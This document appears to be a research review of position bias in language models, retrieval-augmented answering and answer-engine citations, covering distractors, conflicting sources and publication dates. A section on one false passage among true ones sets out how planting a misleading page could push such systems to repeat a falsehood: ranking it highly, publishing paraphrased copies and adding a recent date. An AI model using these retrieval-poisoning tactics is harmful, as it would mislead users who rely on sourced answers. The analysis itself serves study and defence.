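Wu and colleagues proved that in a network of causal attention layers without residual connections, the first token's weight approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The weight on a later token *j* shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where t is the number of layers and ε is a small positive constant. The proof assumes fixed bounds on the query and key matrices and on the product of the value matrices. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the shift toward the first token but doesn't stop it.

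Deep models in use don't collapse onto their first token. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch between theory and practice as an open problem, which Chowdhury and another group have since addressed by adding residual connections.

Chowdhury's claim is that the U-shape exists before training starts. In a network with random weights, queries and keys have nothing to do with each other, so attention is roughly even, as in the four-token example. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating random vectors produces equally random vectors. If *x* is a token's place as a fraction of the text and *H* the number of layers, attention without residual connections gives an influence of

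ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position. With more layers, the influence rises without limit towards the start of the text. The residual connections add a spike at the last token.

To test the theory, Chowdhury built Qwen2-0.5B's 24-layer network with random weights, fed it 2,048 tokens, and measured the gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each token's vector would alter the output. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE hardly changed this result. Influence varied with position in the same way in untrained GPT-2 networks.

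Averaged over 200 texts, influence in the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B still followed a U-shaped curve, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also spread the spike at the last token over the final 10 to 15% of the text. This matters for documents near the end, which would otherwise have the least influence under the theory. So even in this account, much of the recency effect that could benefit a source comes from training.

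Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model each layer of a trained network as in the table, with attention contributing a share λ and the residual copy 1 − λ, but they measure λ for each layer instead of assuming a value. They prove that the causal mask moves influence towards the start as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. The proof about masking assumes that attention never shifts back towards the beginning from one token to the next. In their measurements, averaged over many texts, this assumption failed in at most one in a million comparisons for models with ALiBi and about 0.4% for those with RoPE.

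They compared the predictions with gradients in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The poor result for one half fits the table, since these models have 28 to 80 layers. The researchers estimated λ without using the gradients, so the close match doesn't come from fitting λ to them.

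They also rescaled the output of attention in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would rise or fall, which is stronger evidence for the theory than a matching curve.

Chowdhury objects that measurements of trained models can't separate the effects of design and learning. For models with ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues did remove all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. For models with RoPE, they had to average the attention of trained models, so those results also reflect what the models had learned. Most of their measurements used texts of only 256 tokens, but they also ran tests at 2,048.

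### Importance layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that the same words appeared in all ten positions. Scrambling the words left each position's contribution almost unchanged, so the pattern didn't come from the meaning of the text.

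In the early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30 to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth until the last word had nearly all of it. The first two words had their largest share in the early layers, more than 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo.

The rise in recency across the layers does not necessarily contradict the theories, in which early text gains influence with depth. Rahimi and colleagues measure which position's vector matters at a given layer, while the theories concern the influence of the original tokens. After the final layer, the prediction depends only on the last token's vector, but by then that vector may contain a great deal of information from the start of the text. The early layers provide the closer comparison, and there both ends of the text had more than an even share in some of the models.

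A ten-word window is also too short to show much about documents thousands of tokens apart. With 50-word windows, the middle weakened relative to the ends.

### The case for training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced different position effects by changing only what a model had to learn (*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*). They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat the last *n* items, with *n* chosen at random from 1 to 7, so it needed the last item every time but the seventh from last only one time in seven.

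Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list, even though the training answers were shuffled. Training on running span produced a recency effect. Combining the tasks made GPT-2's accuracy on the full list U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled the list almost perfectly, and its preference for the two ends appeared only in which item it recalled first.

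A task closer to ordinary language-model training gave similar results. The models saw a sequence of symbols, then a short stretch of it followed by blanks to fill in. When the researchers combined blanks from anywhere in the sequence with blanks mostly from near the end, accuracy again followed a U-shaped curve, though only slightly in the Llama model.

Recency here follows from the task's requirements, but primacy does not, because free recall gives no item priority. Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy to reading in one direction. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a summary forward, also showed primacy. The encoder-decoder T5, trained on the same task, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to begin recall at any of them. They note that Liu and colleagues had also found weaker position effects in encoder-decoder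 models. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask, so the comparison doesn't prove that the mask is responsible.

Results from other networks complicate this explanation. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained two networks that don't use attention to recognize whether a number had appeared in a list. The state-space model, which keeps a running summary of its input, recognized the first items best. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, recognized items from all positions equally well. Primacy can therefore arise without attention, and processing a list in one direction isn't enough to produce it, since both networks did that.

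Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers of their models that had strong attention sinks. Primacy disappeared, as did GPT-2's U-shape, while running span was hardly affected. But GPT-2's accuracy in free recall fell across the whole list, and disrupting an entire layer removes more than its sink. In further tests, disrupting attention to positions other than the first caused only local losses, which supports a special role for the first token.

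Wu and colleagues' experiments also support the training account. They trained small attention networks to find the matching item among eight and report its label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured the beginning, and no U-shaped preference for both ends appeared. When the match was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with positional encodings developed that U-shaped preference. Without positional encodings, networks with a causal mask learned to favour only the first position.

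MIT's news article about the study, *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), describes the U-shaped result but doesn't mention that it depended on this training data. The article does name training data as one cause of position bias, and it quotes the lead author, Xinyi Wu, advising developers with biased data to fine-tune their models as well as adjust the design.

The most direct test of training data's role involves retrievers, which rank documents instead of writing answers. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* trained copies of eight models (four encoders and four decoders) on about 41,000 questions. Depending on the copy, the evidence was always at the beginning of a document, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly across the three positions. All eight models learned to favour the position where the evidence had been in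 training, including the middle. Spreading the evidence evenly reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%.

Before this training, the encoders slightly favoured the beginning and the decoders the end, but the training data outweighed both tendencies. The same design can therefore produce opposite biases, at least for positions within a document. A chat model has to handle many documents and write an answer, so its bias may be harder to change.

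### Whether the U-shape is unavoidable

Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is a "structural inevitability" of deep decoder-only transformers, but writes in the introduction that the bias may not be insurmountable. Only the second statement fits the evidence, because the table includes cases without a U-shaped curve, and these differ from the others only in depth and in the strength of the residual copy.

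*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Huan and Yuan analyse a more general transformer, with learned attention and feed-forward networks, and examine how sensitive its output is to each position. The causal mask can amplify early positions only if attention meets certain conditions. Residual connections can carry a preference for the end back through the layers, but they don't create that preference. Proving that the profile is U-shaped requires further limits on how much influence reaches the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues also say that not every network covered by their theory must have a U-shaped profile.

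A network whose average influence is strongly U-shaped across positions can still answer well when the needed fact is in the middle. In the four-token example with equal mixing, suppose token 2 contains that fact, and token 4 gives it 90% of its attention in the second layer and splits the rest evenly among the others. Token 2's weight in the final vector rises from 0.19 to 0.40, higher than any other token's. An average over many texts hides such cases, because the relevant token is in a different place each time.

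The small position gaps that Li and colleagues found in current models are consistent with this kind of compensation, but they don't show how it happens. According to the masking theory, more layers should strengthen primacy, and larger models usually have more layers. If influence translated directly into accuracy, larger models should have had larger gaps than small models, but most had smaller ones.

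The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts better than either alone. The causal mask favours early text, positional encodings and residual connections favour text near the end, and training determines how strongly these biases affect the answer. Nearly all the experiments that vary training use small networks or artificial tasks, so how much each cause contributes in a large model is unknown.

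### How to separate the two accounts

Training identical decoder-only models on data that differ only in where the useful information is could test whether the U-shaped accuracy curve comes mainly from the models' design or from their training data. If it comes mainly from the design, accuracy should still dip in the middle after training on evenly spread information. Salvatore and colleagues' results suggest instead that the advantage of the start would remain but the advantage of the end would disappear. Wu and colleagues found this second pattern in small networks, but those networks had to match only eight items.

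The opposite experiment would keep the data fixed and change the mask. Wu and colleagues also analysed a mask that lets every token attend to the whole opening part of the sequence. In theory, influence then spreads over all the tokens in that part instead of concentrating on the first. If a model trained with this mask over its documents showed the same U-shaped pattern in its answers as an ordinary model, the causal mask could not be the main cause of that pattern.

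For both accounts, researchers also need to measure influence and accuracy in the same model while moving the same source through the context. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy for later work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the gradient measures retrieval. Rescaling attention changed influence as predicted, so researchers could use it to test the link. If accuracy at each position changed along with influence, correcting attention should help the model use sources in the middle. If accuracy stayed the same, the correction would remove a difference in influence that training had already made harmless.

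## When retrieved passages compete or contradict one another

In the experiments on finding a fact, one passage contained the answer and the model could ignore the rest. Search results are often harder to use, because they can include strong distractors and passages that contradict each other.

### The distracting effect

Some passages without the answer do much more harm than others. Cuconasu and colleagues measure the harm with the distracting effect, a quantity they take from earlier work by Amiraz and colleagues. A model receives a question *q* and a passage *p* that lacks the answer, along with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

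DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. If the question is when a museum opens on Sundays, for example, a page with its weekday hours would probably score high and a page about its architect would score low.

They then moved one hard distractor through a list of weak ones and measured how often Qwen 2.5 7B answered from the list, although no passage in it contained the answer. The model did so 36–44% of the time when the hard distractor was at the beginning or end, and 28–34% when it was in between. Hard distractors therefore have more influence in the same positions where useful passages do.

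In the next test, one of five passages did contain the answer. The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent, averaged over 1,500 questions from three datasets.

| Hard distractor | Answer in 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, wherever the useful passage was. The distractor's own position mattered much less. In the three columns with scores for both distractor positions, moving it from third to last place lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, though accuracy rose slightly in one of them.

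The type of distractor can also determine whether there is a position effect. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested four models with five or ten passages, placing the passage that contained the answer in each position in turn. The three larger models (Llama 2 7B, Solar 10.7B and Mixtral 8x7B) showed no significant position effect when the other passages were random, but all three showed one when the others were passages without the answer that a search system had picked as relevant.

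The direction of the effect differed between models. With five passages, moving the answer from first to last place lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45%, compared with 1.16% when the other passages were random. Solar's score fell by 2.72%, while Mixtral's rose by 6.81%. On a second set of questions, Llama 2 did better when the answer was in one of the three middle places than at either end, the reverse of the usual U-shape.

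These models are old, but the result suggests that the small gaps Li and colleagues found among random distractors may understate the gaps in a real search.

### Reordering search results

If a model favours certain positions, software could put the best search results there. Cuconasu and colleagues tried this with four models and the top five passages from a search system, using five orderings:

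- Ranked order puts the top result first.
- Reversed order puts the top result last, next to the question.
- "Best use" gives the top results the positions where the model had made best use of a useful passage in the controlled test. For Qwen, the top result went fifth and the second result went first.
- "Least distraction" gives the top results the positions where a hard distractor had done the least harm. For Qwen, the top result went third.
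- Shuffled order is random.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Best use | Least distraction | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

No ordering differed significantly from shuffling, and the largest gain over it was 1.3 points. Ranked order, the usual default, came last or joint last with every model. Putting the top result furthest from the question may lower scores slightly, or the pattern may be due to chance.

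Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the hard distractors among the top results, which also have more influence when they are in a favoured position. The better search systems returned more harmful distractors.

The benefit of better placement would also be limited because the top results in the test often include several useful passages, which give the model more than one chance to find the answer. In the controlled test without a hard distractor, Qwen averaged 80.3% across the five positions and scored 82.7% at the best one, so perfect placement would beat random placement by only 2.4 points.

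The choice of search system mattered far more. With passages in ranked order, Qwen answered 51.2% of questions correctly when a keyword search supplied the passages. Re-ranking those results with a second model raised accuracy to 59.3%, and it reached 68.5% when the first search matched passages by meaning instead of keywords.

The study covers only open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, factual questions, and lists of five or ten passages. Order might matter more in longer lists or for questions that require several passages. *Rank4Gen* (2026) reports that performance varies substantially with which passages are selected and how they are ordered, even when every passage is relevant. However, part of that experiment tried every possible order of the relevant passages (120 orders for five passages), so some of the spread may be due to chance.

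Position is also confounded with quality in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which estimated how much each passage contributed to a model's answer. The first passages contributed most when the list was in ranked order, but contributions were even across positions when the list was shuffled. The early passages had probably contributed more because of their content, although the prompt also described the list as ranked.

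### When two sources disagree

Unlike a distractor, which lacks the answer, a contradictory source gives a different one. Such conflicts are common on some topics. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* collected about ten web passages for each of 1,814 real questions and found explicit contradictions for 57.2% of the questions.

The simplest test of order uses one document on each side of a question. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) did this in *When Evidence Conflicts* with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. The table gives the average accuracy of six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

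| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

All six models did better when the correct document came first. The difference ranged from 2.1 points (not statistically significant) for Qwen3.5-9B to 19.3 points for Phi-4. Even in that order, they did no better with both documents than with none.

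The average difference of 11.1 points understates how many answers depended on order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Reversing the documents changed 18.6% of answers on average. Each question had only two possible answers, so every change either corrected an answer or spoiled one. If *a* is the share of questions that a model got right only with the correct document first, and *b* the share it got right only with that document second, then

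a + b = 18.6% and a − b = 11.1%

which makes *a* about 15% and *b* about 4%. Qwen3.5-9B changed 11.4% of its answers even though its accuracy hardly moved. Random word choice can't explain these changes, because the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly instead of generating text.

A model's confidence is a poor indicator of this problem. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of almost 100% to "yes" with the documents in one order and to "no" with them in the other. Han and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the three quarters of questions on which the models were most confident. Accuracy was 5.9 points higher than on the full set when the incorrect document came first and the correct one second, but 1.2 points lower when the models were given only the incorrect document.

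*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) examined whether models keep the answer they would give without any documents. Its dataset contains 1,635 contested questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web passages arguing for either side. In the order test, models read one passage that confirmed their initial answer and one that opposed it. They were more likely to keep the answer when the confirming passage came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%. Because the initial answer may be wrong, putting the confirming passage first can also make a model more likely to keep a mistake.

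Repetition also affected how often models changed their answers. Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer. All four changed their answers more often when the passages were paraphrases of a single passage than when they were distinct. Llama changed its answer on 69.8% of questions with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct passages. With only one or two passages, distinct ones changed Llama's answer more often, but paraphrases became more effective as the number of passages grew.

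### Reasoning models and order

The first source doesn't have the advantage in every model. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested 12 models on 802 questions, each paired with ordinary text and a list of triples, which are facts in a fixed form such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). In one test the triples were false, and in the other the text was. The researchers warned the models that the evidence might conflict and measured the share of answers that were exactly right.

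Four of the models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, did better in both tests when the correct evidence came first. Another four, including DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning, did better in both when it came second. For the remaining four, the better order depended on which kind of evidence was false.

Order had a smaller effect on the reasoning models. The absolute difference between the two orders averaged 5.1 points for the nine general models and 2.2 points for the three reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a closer comparison because Zhao and colleagues tested it with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its gap fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points when the triples were false, and from 7.6 to 4.5 points when the text was false. However, GPT-5.1 had gaps of less than one point in both tests, although the study counts it as a general model.

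A model can be insensitive to order and still handle contradictions badly. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87% of questions when all the evidence was correct, but to only 32% when the triples were false. Some of the drop may come from answers that named both possibilities, which counted as wrong.

Reasoning can also lead a model to rely on the wrong source because of something other than position. In one case, the triples correctly gave New York City as Nixon's place of death, while a false passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when it answered directly, but when prompted to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles on the grounds that the passage was more detailed.

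### The position of the question

Studies may disagree about which source has the advantage partly because they put the question in different places. Han and colleagues put the question before the documents, as did Naphade, and the first document had the advantage. Cuconasu and colleagues put it after the passages, and Qwen made the best use of a useful passage, and was most easily distracted by a misleading one, when that passage came last. In all three studies, the source next to the question had the advantage.

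Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, also put the question last, and some of their results fit this pattern. They inserted three contradictory answers to an invented question, such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", into 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and estimated how each answer's position affected which one a model chose.

Llama 3.1 8B favored the third answer over the first only when the answers appeared near the question, at the end of the text. When all three appeared together at the beginning, its odds of choosing the third were 0.12 times its odds of choosing the first. Near the end, the ratio was about 1.5 if the answers followed one another directly, and about 14 if 5% of the text separated each from the next.

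Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-32B preferred the later answers even when all three were at the beginning. Repetition had a more consistent effect, as in Naphade's study. In the basic layout, all eight open models were more likely to choose an answer that appeared five times than one that appeared once, with odds 2 to 63 times as high.

These studies don't prove that closeness to the question causes the advantage, because they also differ in their models, tasks and documents. A direct test would keep two contradictory documents in the same order and move only the question. If the model switched from favouring the first document to favouring the last, that would suggest its preference depends on distance from the question rather than place in the list.

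### Whether the model mentions the conflict

Order would do less harm if the model told the user that its sources disagreed. Most of the models that Kurfalı and Östling tested did not, and on average 82.6% of their responses gave a single answer without mentioning the others. In a trial with 50 texts, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose.

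The wording of the prompt partly explains why models don't mention conflicts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked models to reply with only a person's full name, and in texts of about 1,000 words almost every reply gave one name and left out the alternative. When the researchers removed that restriction, the models mentioned more conflicts but still left out a large majority. When Naphade asked models directly about conflicts between the passages, the models recognized them at least 89.8% of the time. A model that can recognize a contradiction may therefore still fail to report it unless the prompt asks.

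A model's ability to detect contradictions can also depend on where the conflicting documents appear in the context. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), Claude 3 Sonnet's success varied by 18.8 points depending on their positions, but by only 0.7 points when it reasoned step by step.

### Late in the context or late in time

In an email thread or a log, the newest entry usually comes last. A model that relies on it may be responding to its position, its date or both. An experimenter can separate the two effects by putting the newer source first in some trials and last in others.

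In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave models invented risk readings alongside written summaries that conflicted with them. In one example, a patient's readings rise to nearly 1 by 14:09, while a summary describes the risk as low between 14:26 and 14:33. The model has to predict whether the risk at 14:34 will be above or below 0.5. The newer source, sometimes the numbers and sometimes the text, was always correct. They tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using 2,000 cases in each setting.

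When the two sources covered the same period, nearly all the models were more accurate if the correct source came last. When one source was newer, the models relied on it much more consistently, and most relied on it more often when it came last. Gemma 2 9B was highly accurate in either order, so a clear date can largely override position.

Relying on the newer source made sense in this test because it described the patient closer to the time in question. The models used other information about the sources less well. A note that a source came from corrupted data influenced them less than a date did. When the prompt gave the correct readings first and then a false prediction from a forecasting tool, the Qwen3 models and Gemma often scored close to zero.

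Dates can also change a model's preferences when the content stays the same. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Passages with recent dates rose in every model's ranking, though larger models were less sensitive to the dates. The average year of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

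In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They gave the passage that the model had preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025. This reversed up to 25% of preferences on average, depending on the model. Position can't account for the reversals, because the passages stayed in the same order.

A passage's date can also affect its position. Some search systems use a language model to re-rank their results, so a recent date can move a passage up the list before the answering model reads it. An experiment that starts from the re-ranked list would miss this effect.

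The date attached to a source may be when software fetched the page, not when its content was written, so a page written years ago may have today's date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) assigned different fetch dates to older and newer versions of Wikipedia pages and tested both orders with five models. The assigned dates could change which answer a model gave. A system that passes on fetch dates should therefore label them as fetch dates and, where possible, also give the date of the last revision.

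### One false passage among true ones

Someone may be able to make a model repeat a falsehood just by planting a false page that looks like an ordinary source. A filter that looks for commands would not catch the page, because it needs no instructions to work.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested how misleading documents affect systems that search for sources and write up their findings. Without planted material, none of the systems reached the false conclusion the researchers had chosen. With one misleading document, they reached it in 54.7% of cases on average. With five, the rate rose only to 58.3%. The experiment varied the number of documents but not their position.

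An experimenter could measure the effect of position by putting one false passage in each place among, say, nine true ones and asking the same questions each time. Existing experiments only come close to this. Cuconasu and colleagues moved a hard distractor through a list, but a hard distractor can mislead without containing anything false. Han and colleagues used documents that contradicted the correct answer, but they paired each with only one true document, so they couldn't test a middle position or a false document opposed by several true ones.

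Han and colleagues' results still suggest that including the correct document matters more than the order of the two documents. With only the incorrect document, the models averaged 42.5% accuracy. Adding the correct document raised accuracy to 71.4% when the incorrect one came first and to 82.5% when it came second. The correct document therefore added at least 28.9 points, while the order changed accuracy by 11.1. If the same holds for longer lists, a false page does the most damage when no true page reaches the context.

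An attacker usually can't choose a page's exact position but can try to get it ranked highly. In a system that lists results in ranked order, this would put the false page near the beginning. Publishing several paraphrased versions could do more harm, because they could displace true pages from the results. Naphade's results suggest that repetition itself can persuade a model, although extra documents added little in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. A recent date, which is easy to add, might also help the false page.

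Naphade recommends removing duplicate evidence and randomizing the order of documents. Randomizing would take away the benefit of ranking first, but the false page would still be in the context. In Han and colleagues' test, random ordering would give an average accuracy of about 77%, better than the 71.4% with the incorrect document first but 5 points lower than with no documents.

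## How rank affects which sources are cited

An answer engine is a search product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, that writes an answer and links to some of the pages it found. A page's position could affect whether it gets a link, even if the wording of the answer stays the same.

The engine first decides whether to search the web at all. If it does, it turns the question into search queries, receives a ranked list of pages and passes text from them to the model. The model writes the answer and marks which page supports each sentence, and software turns these marks into links. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, breaks the chance that a page gets a citation into three factors:

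P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Position in the context can change only the last factor, and the other two can be small. Martinez reports that Schulte and colleagues repeatedly asked several engines the same questions and found that ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs.

### What a citation is evidence of

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the page to produce the claim. If a model writes a fact from memory and then adds a citation, the citation can be correct but unfaithful. Up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment were unfaithful, though readers may take a link to mean that the model got the claim from that page.

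In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of these sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

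The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1 to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with web pages. Random variation can't explain these moves, because the model always chose its most probable next word and so would have given the same answer to the same input. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers cited no more faithfully than the original model.

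The test shows that matching words can affect which source a model cites. It is weaker evidence about which source the model relied on, because the altered plot summary contained part of the answer and the model may have read that part there.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model each question once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, so the process that attaches a citation may be partly separate from the one that produces the answer. This was one small model with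 one short document at a time.

An experiment on citations measures which pages get visible credit. Moving a page could change whether the answer links to it without changing what the answer says, or the reverse. The experiment also has to define visible credit, because some engines list sources that the answer never refers to. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that such sources made up 39.3% of the listed citations on the Chinese platforms that label them.

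### Three controlled experiments

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models a question about a product and a simulated search result containing two pages, then recorded which page each model linked to first. To make the pages, they took 100 product reviews, replaced the brands with invented names, and had GPT-4o generate pairs of pages that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the page gave a price. Each model completed 42,000 trials.

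For 17 of the factors, each page came first in half the trials so that order would not favour either page. The test of the remaining factor, position, used pages that were otherwise matched and ran 1,200 trials per model. Only 7,200 of all the trials were therefore designed to measure the effect of position.

In those trials, the page listed first almost always got the first link. Vishwakarma and colleagues report odds ranging from 1,795 to 1 (a probability of 99.9%) for GPT-5 Mini to more than 10,000 to 1 for four of the six models.

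The exact odds mean little, though. A regression can't estimate odds precisely when one outcome hardly ever occurs, and the fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a warning. The odds also describe a typical pair of pages, and the average over all pairs can be different. If the pairs varied widely (with a standard deviation of 5 in log-odds), typical odds of 1,795 to 1 would mean that the first page won about 92% of trials overall.

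Selvam and Ghosh instead used real searches by their GPT-5.4 agent. They took 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, the target, both as plain prose and with headings and lists. They also swapped the order of the two pages, and the model wrote a new answer for each combination of order and format.

The target was cited at least once 7.9 percentage points more often when it was the higher-ranked of the two (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9). This was one of 16 secondary tests, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.35). In 56 other pairs, which kept the original text, the difference was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4).

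These two results conflict less than they seem to. If the two sets of pairs are independent, averaging the results with more weight on the more precise one gives about 3 points, with an interval from −1 to 7. This is consistent with either no effect or a modest advantage for the higher page.

One pair came from a question about whether an infrequent traveller should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry, two US border programmes. The target, a Q&A page about Global Entry, was fifth in the search results and got no citations. It got one citation when it swapped places with the first result, a page about Mobile Passport Control from the same government website. The Mobile Passport Control page got between five and seven citations in either position, so the target did not displace it from the answer.

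In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) used 100 questions, 80 about home internet and 20 about business software, with eight real sources for each. They showed two models each source's title and its three paragraphs most similar to the question. They rotated the list so that each source appeared once in each of the eight positions, and repeated the test with different rank labels, which gave 9,600 answers.

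OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points before rounding (interval 15.1 to 20.3). Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a source in 57 to 59% of answers wherever the source appeared, and the difference between first and last position was −0.4 points (interval −2.3 to 1.6).

| Experiment | Sources | Usual citations in an answer | What counts | Advantage of the earlier place |
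|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues, six models | 2 | One link | First link | Almost always wins |
| Selvam and Ghosh, GPT-5.4 | About 12 | 29 markers for 6 pages | Any citation | 7.9 points, and 0.0 in other pairs |
| Chen and Koudas, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | About half the sources | Any citation | 17.6 points, first against last |
| Chen and Koudas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8 | More than half the sources | Any citation | None (−0.4 points) |

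### Why the results differ

In the position test by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the two pages contained the same facts and were nearly the same length, so even a slight tendency to use the first page could decide every trial. Position mattered less when the pages differed in relevance. The model favored a page about the right product over one about an unrelated product by odds of at least 221 to 1, with each page coming first in half the trials.

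Real pages are rarely interchangeable. The paired pages that Selvam and Ghosh swapped shared at least one fact, but each could also contain material the other lacked. When an answer compares two border programmes, for example, there is good reason to cite a page about each.

The number of links in an answer also matters. In the experiment with two pages, 86.4% of answers contained exactly one link, so the first page linked was usually the only one. The GPT-5.4 agent's original answers had a median of 29 citation markers spread over six pages, so a lower-ranked page had many more chances to be cited.

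A simple example shows how much this can change the measured effect. Suppose both pages support every claim in an answer, and for each claim the language model independently cites the higher-ranked page 60% of the time and the lower-ranked page 40% of the time. The table shows how often each page would get at least one citation.

| Claims in the answer | Higher page | Lower page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
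| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 99.0% | 92.2% | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The preference is the same in every row, but the difference nearly disappears in long answers. Recording only whether a page is cited can therefore miss a preference that counting its citations would reveal. Selvam and Ghosh found some evidence of this. When the target had headings and lists, it received 48.4% of the pair's citations in the higher position and 37.9% in the lower one, a difference that remained significant after correction. However, the comparison includes only cases where at least one of the two pages was cited in each order, so the outcome partly determined which cases were included.

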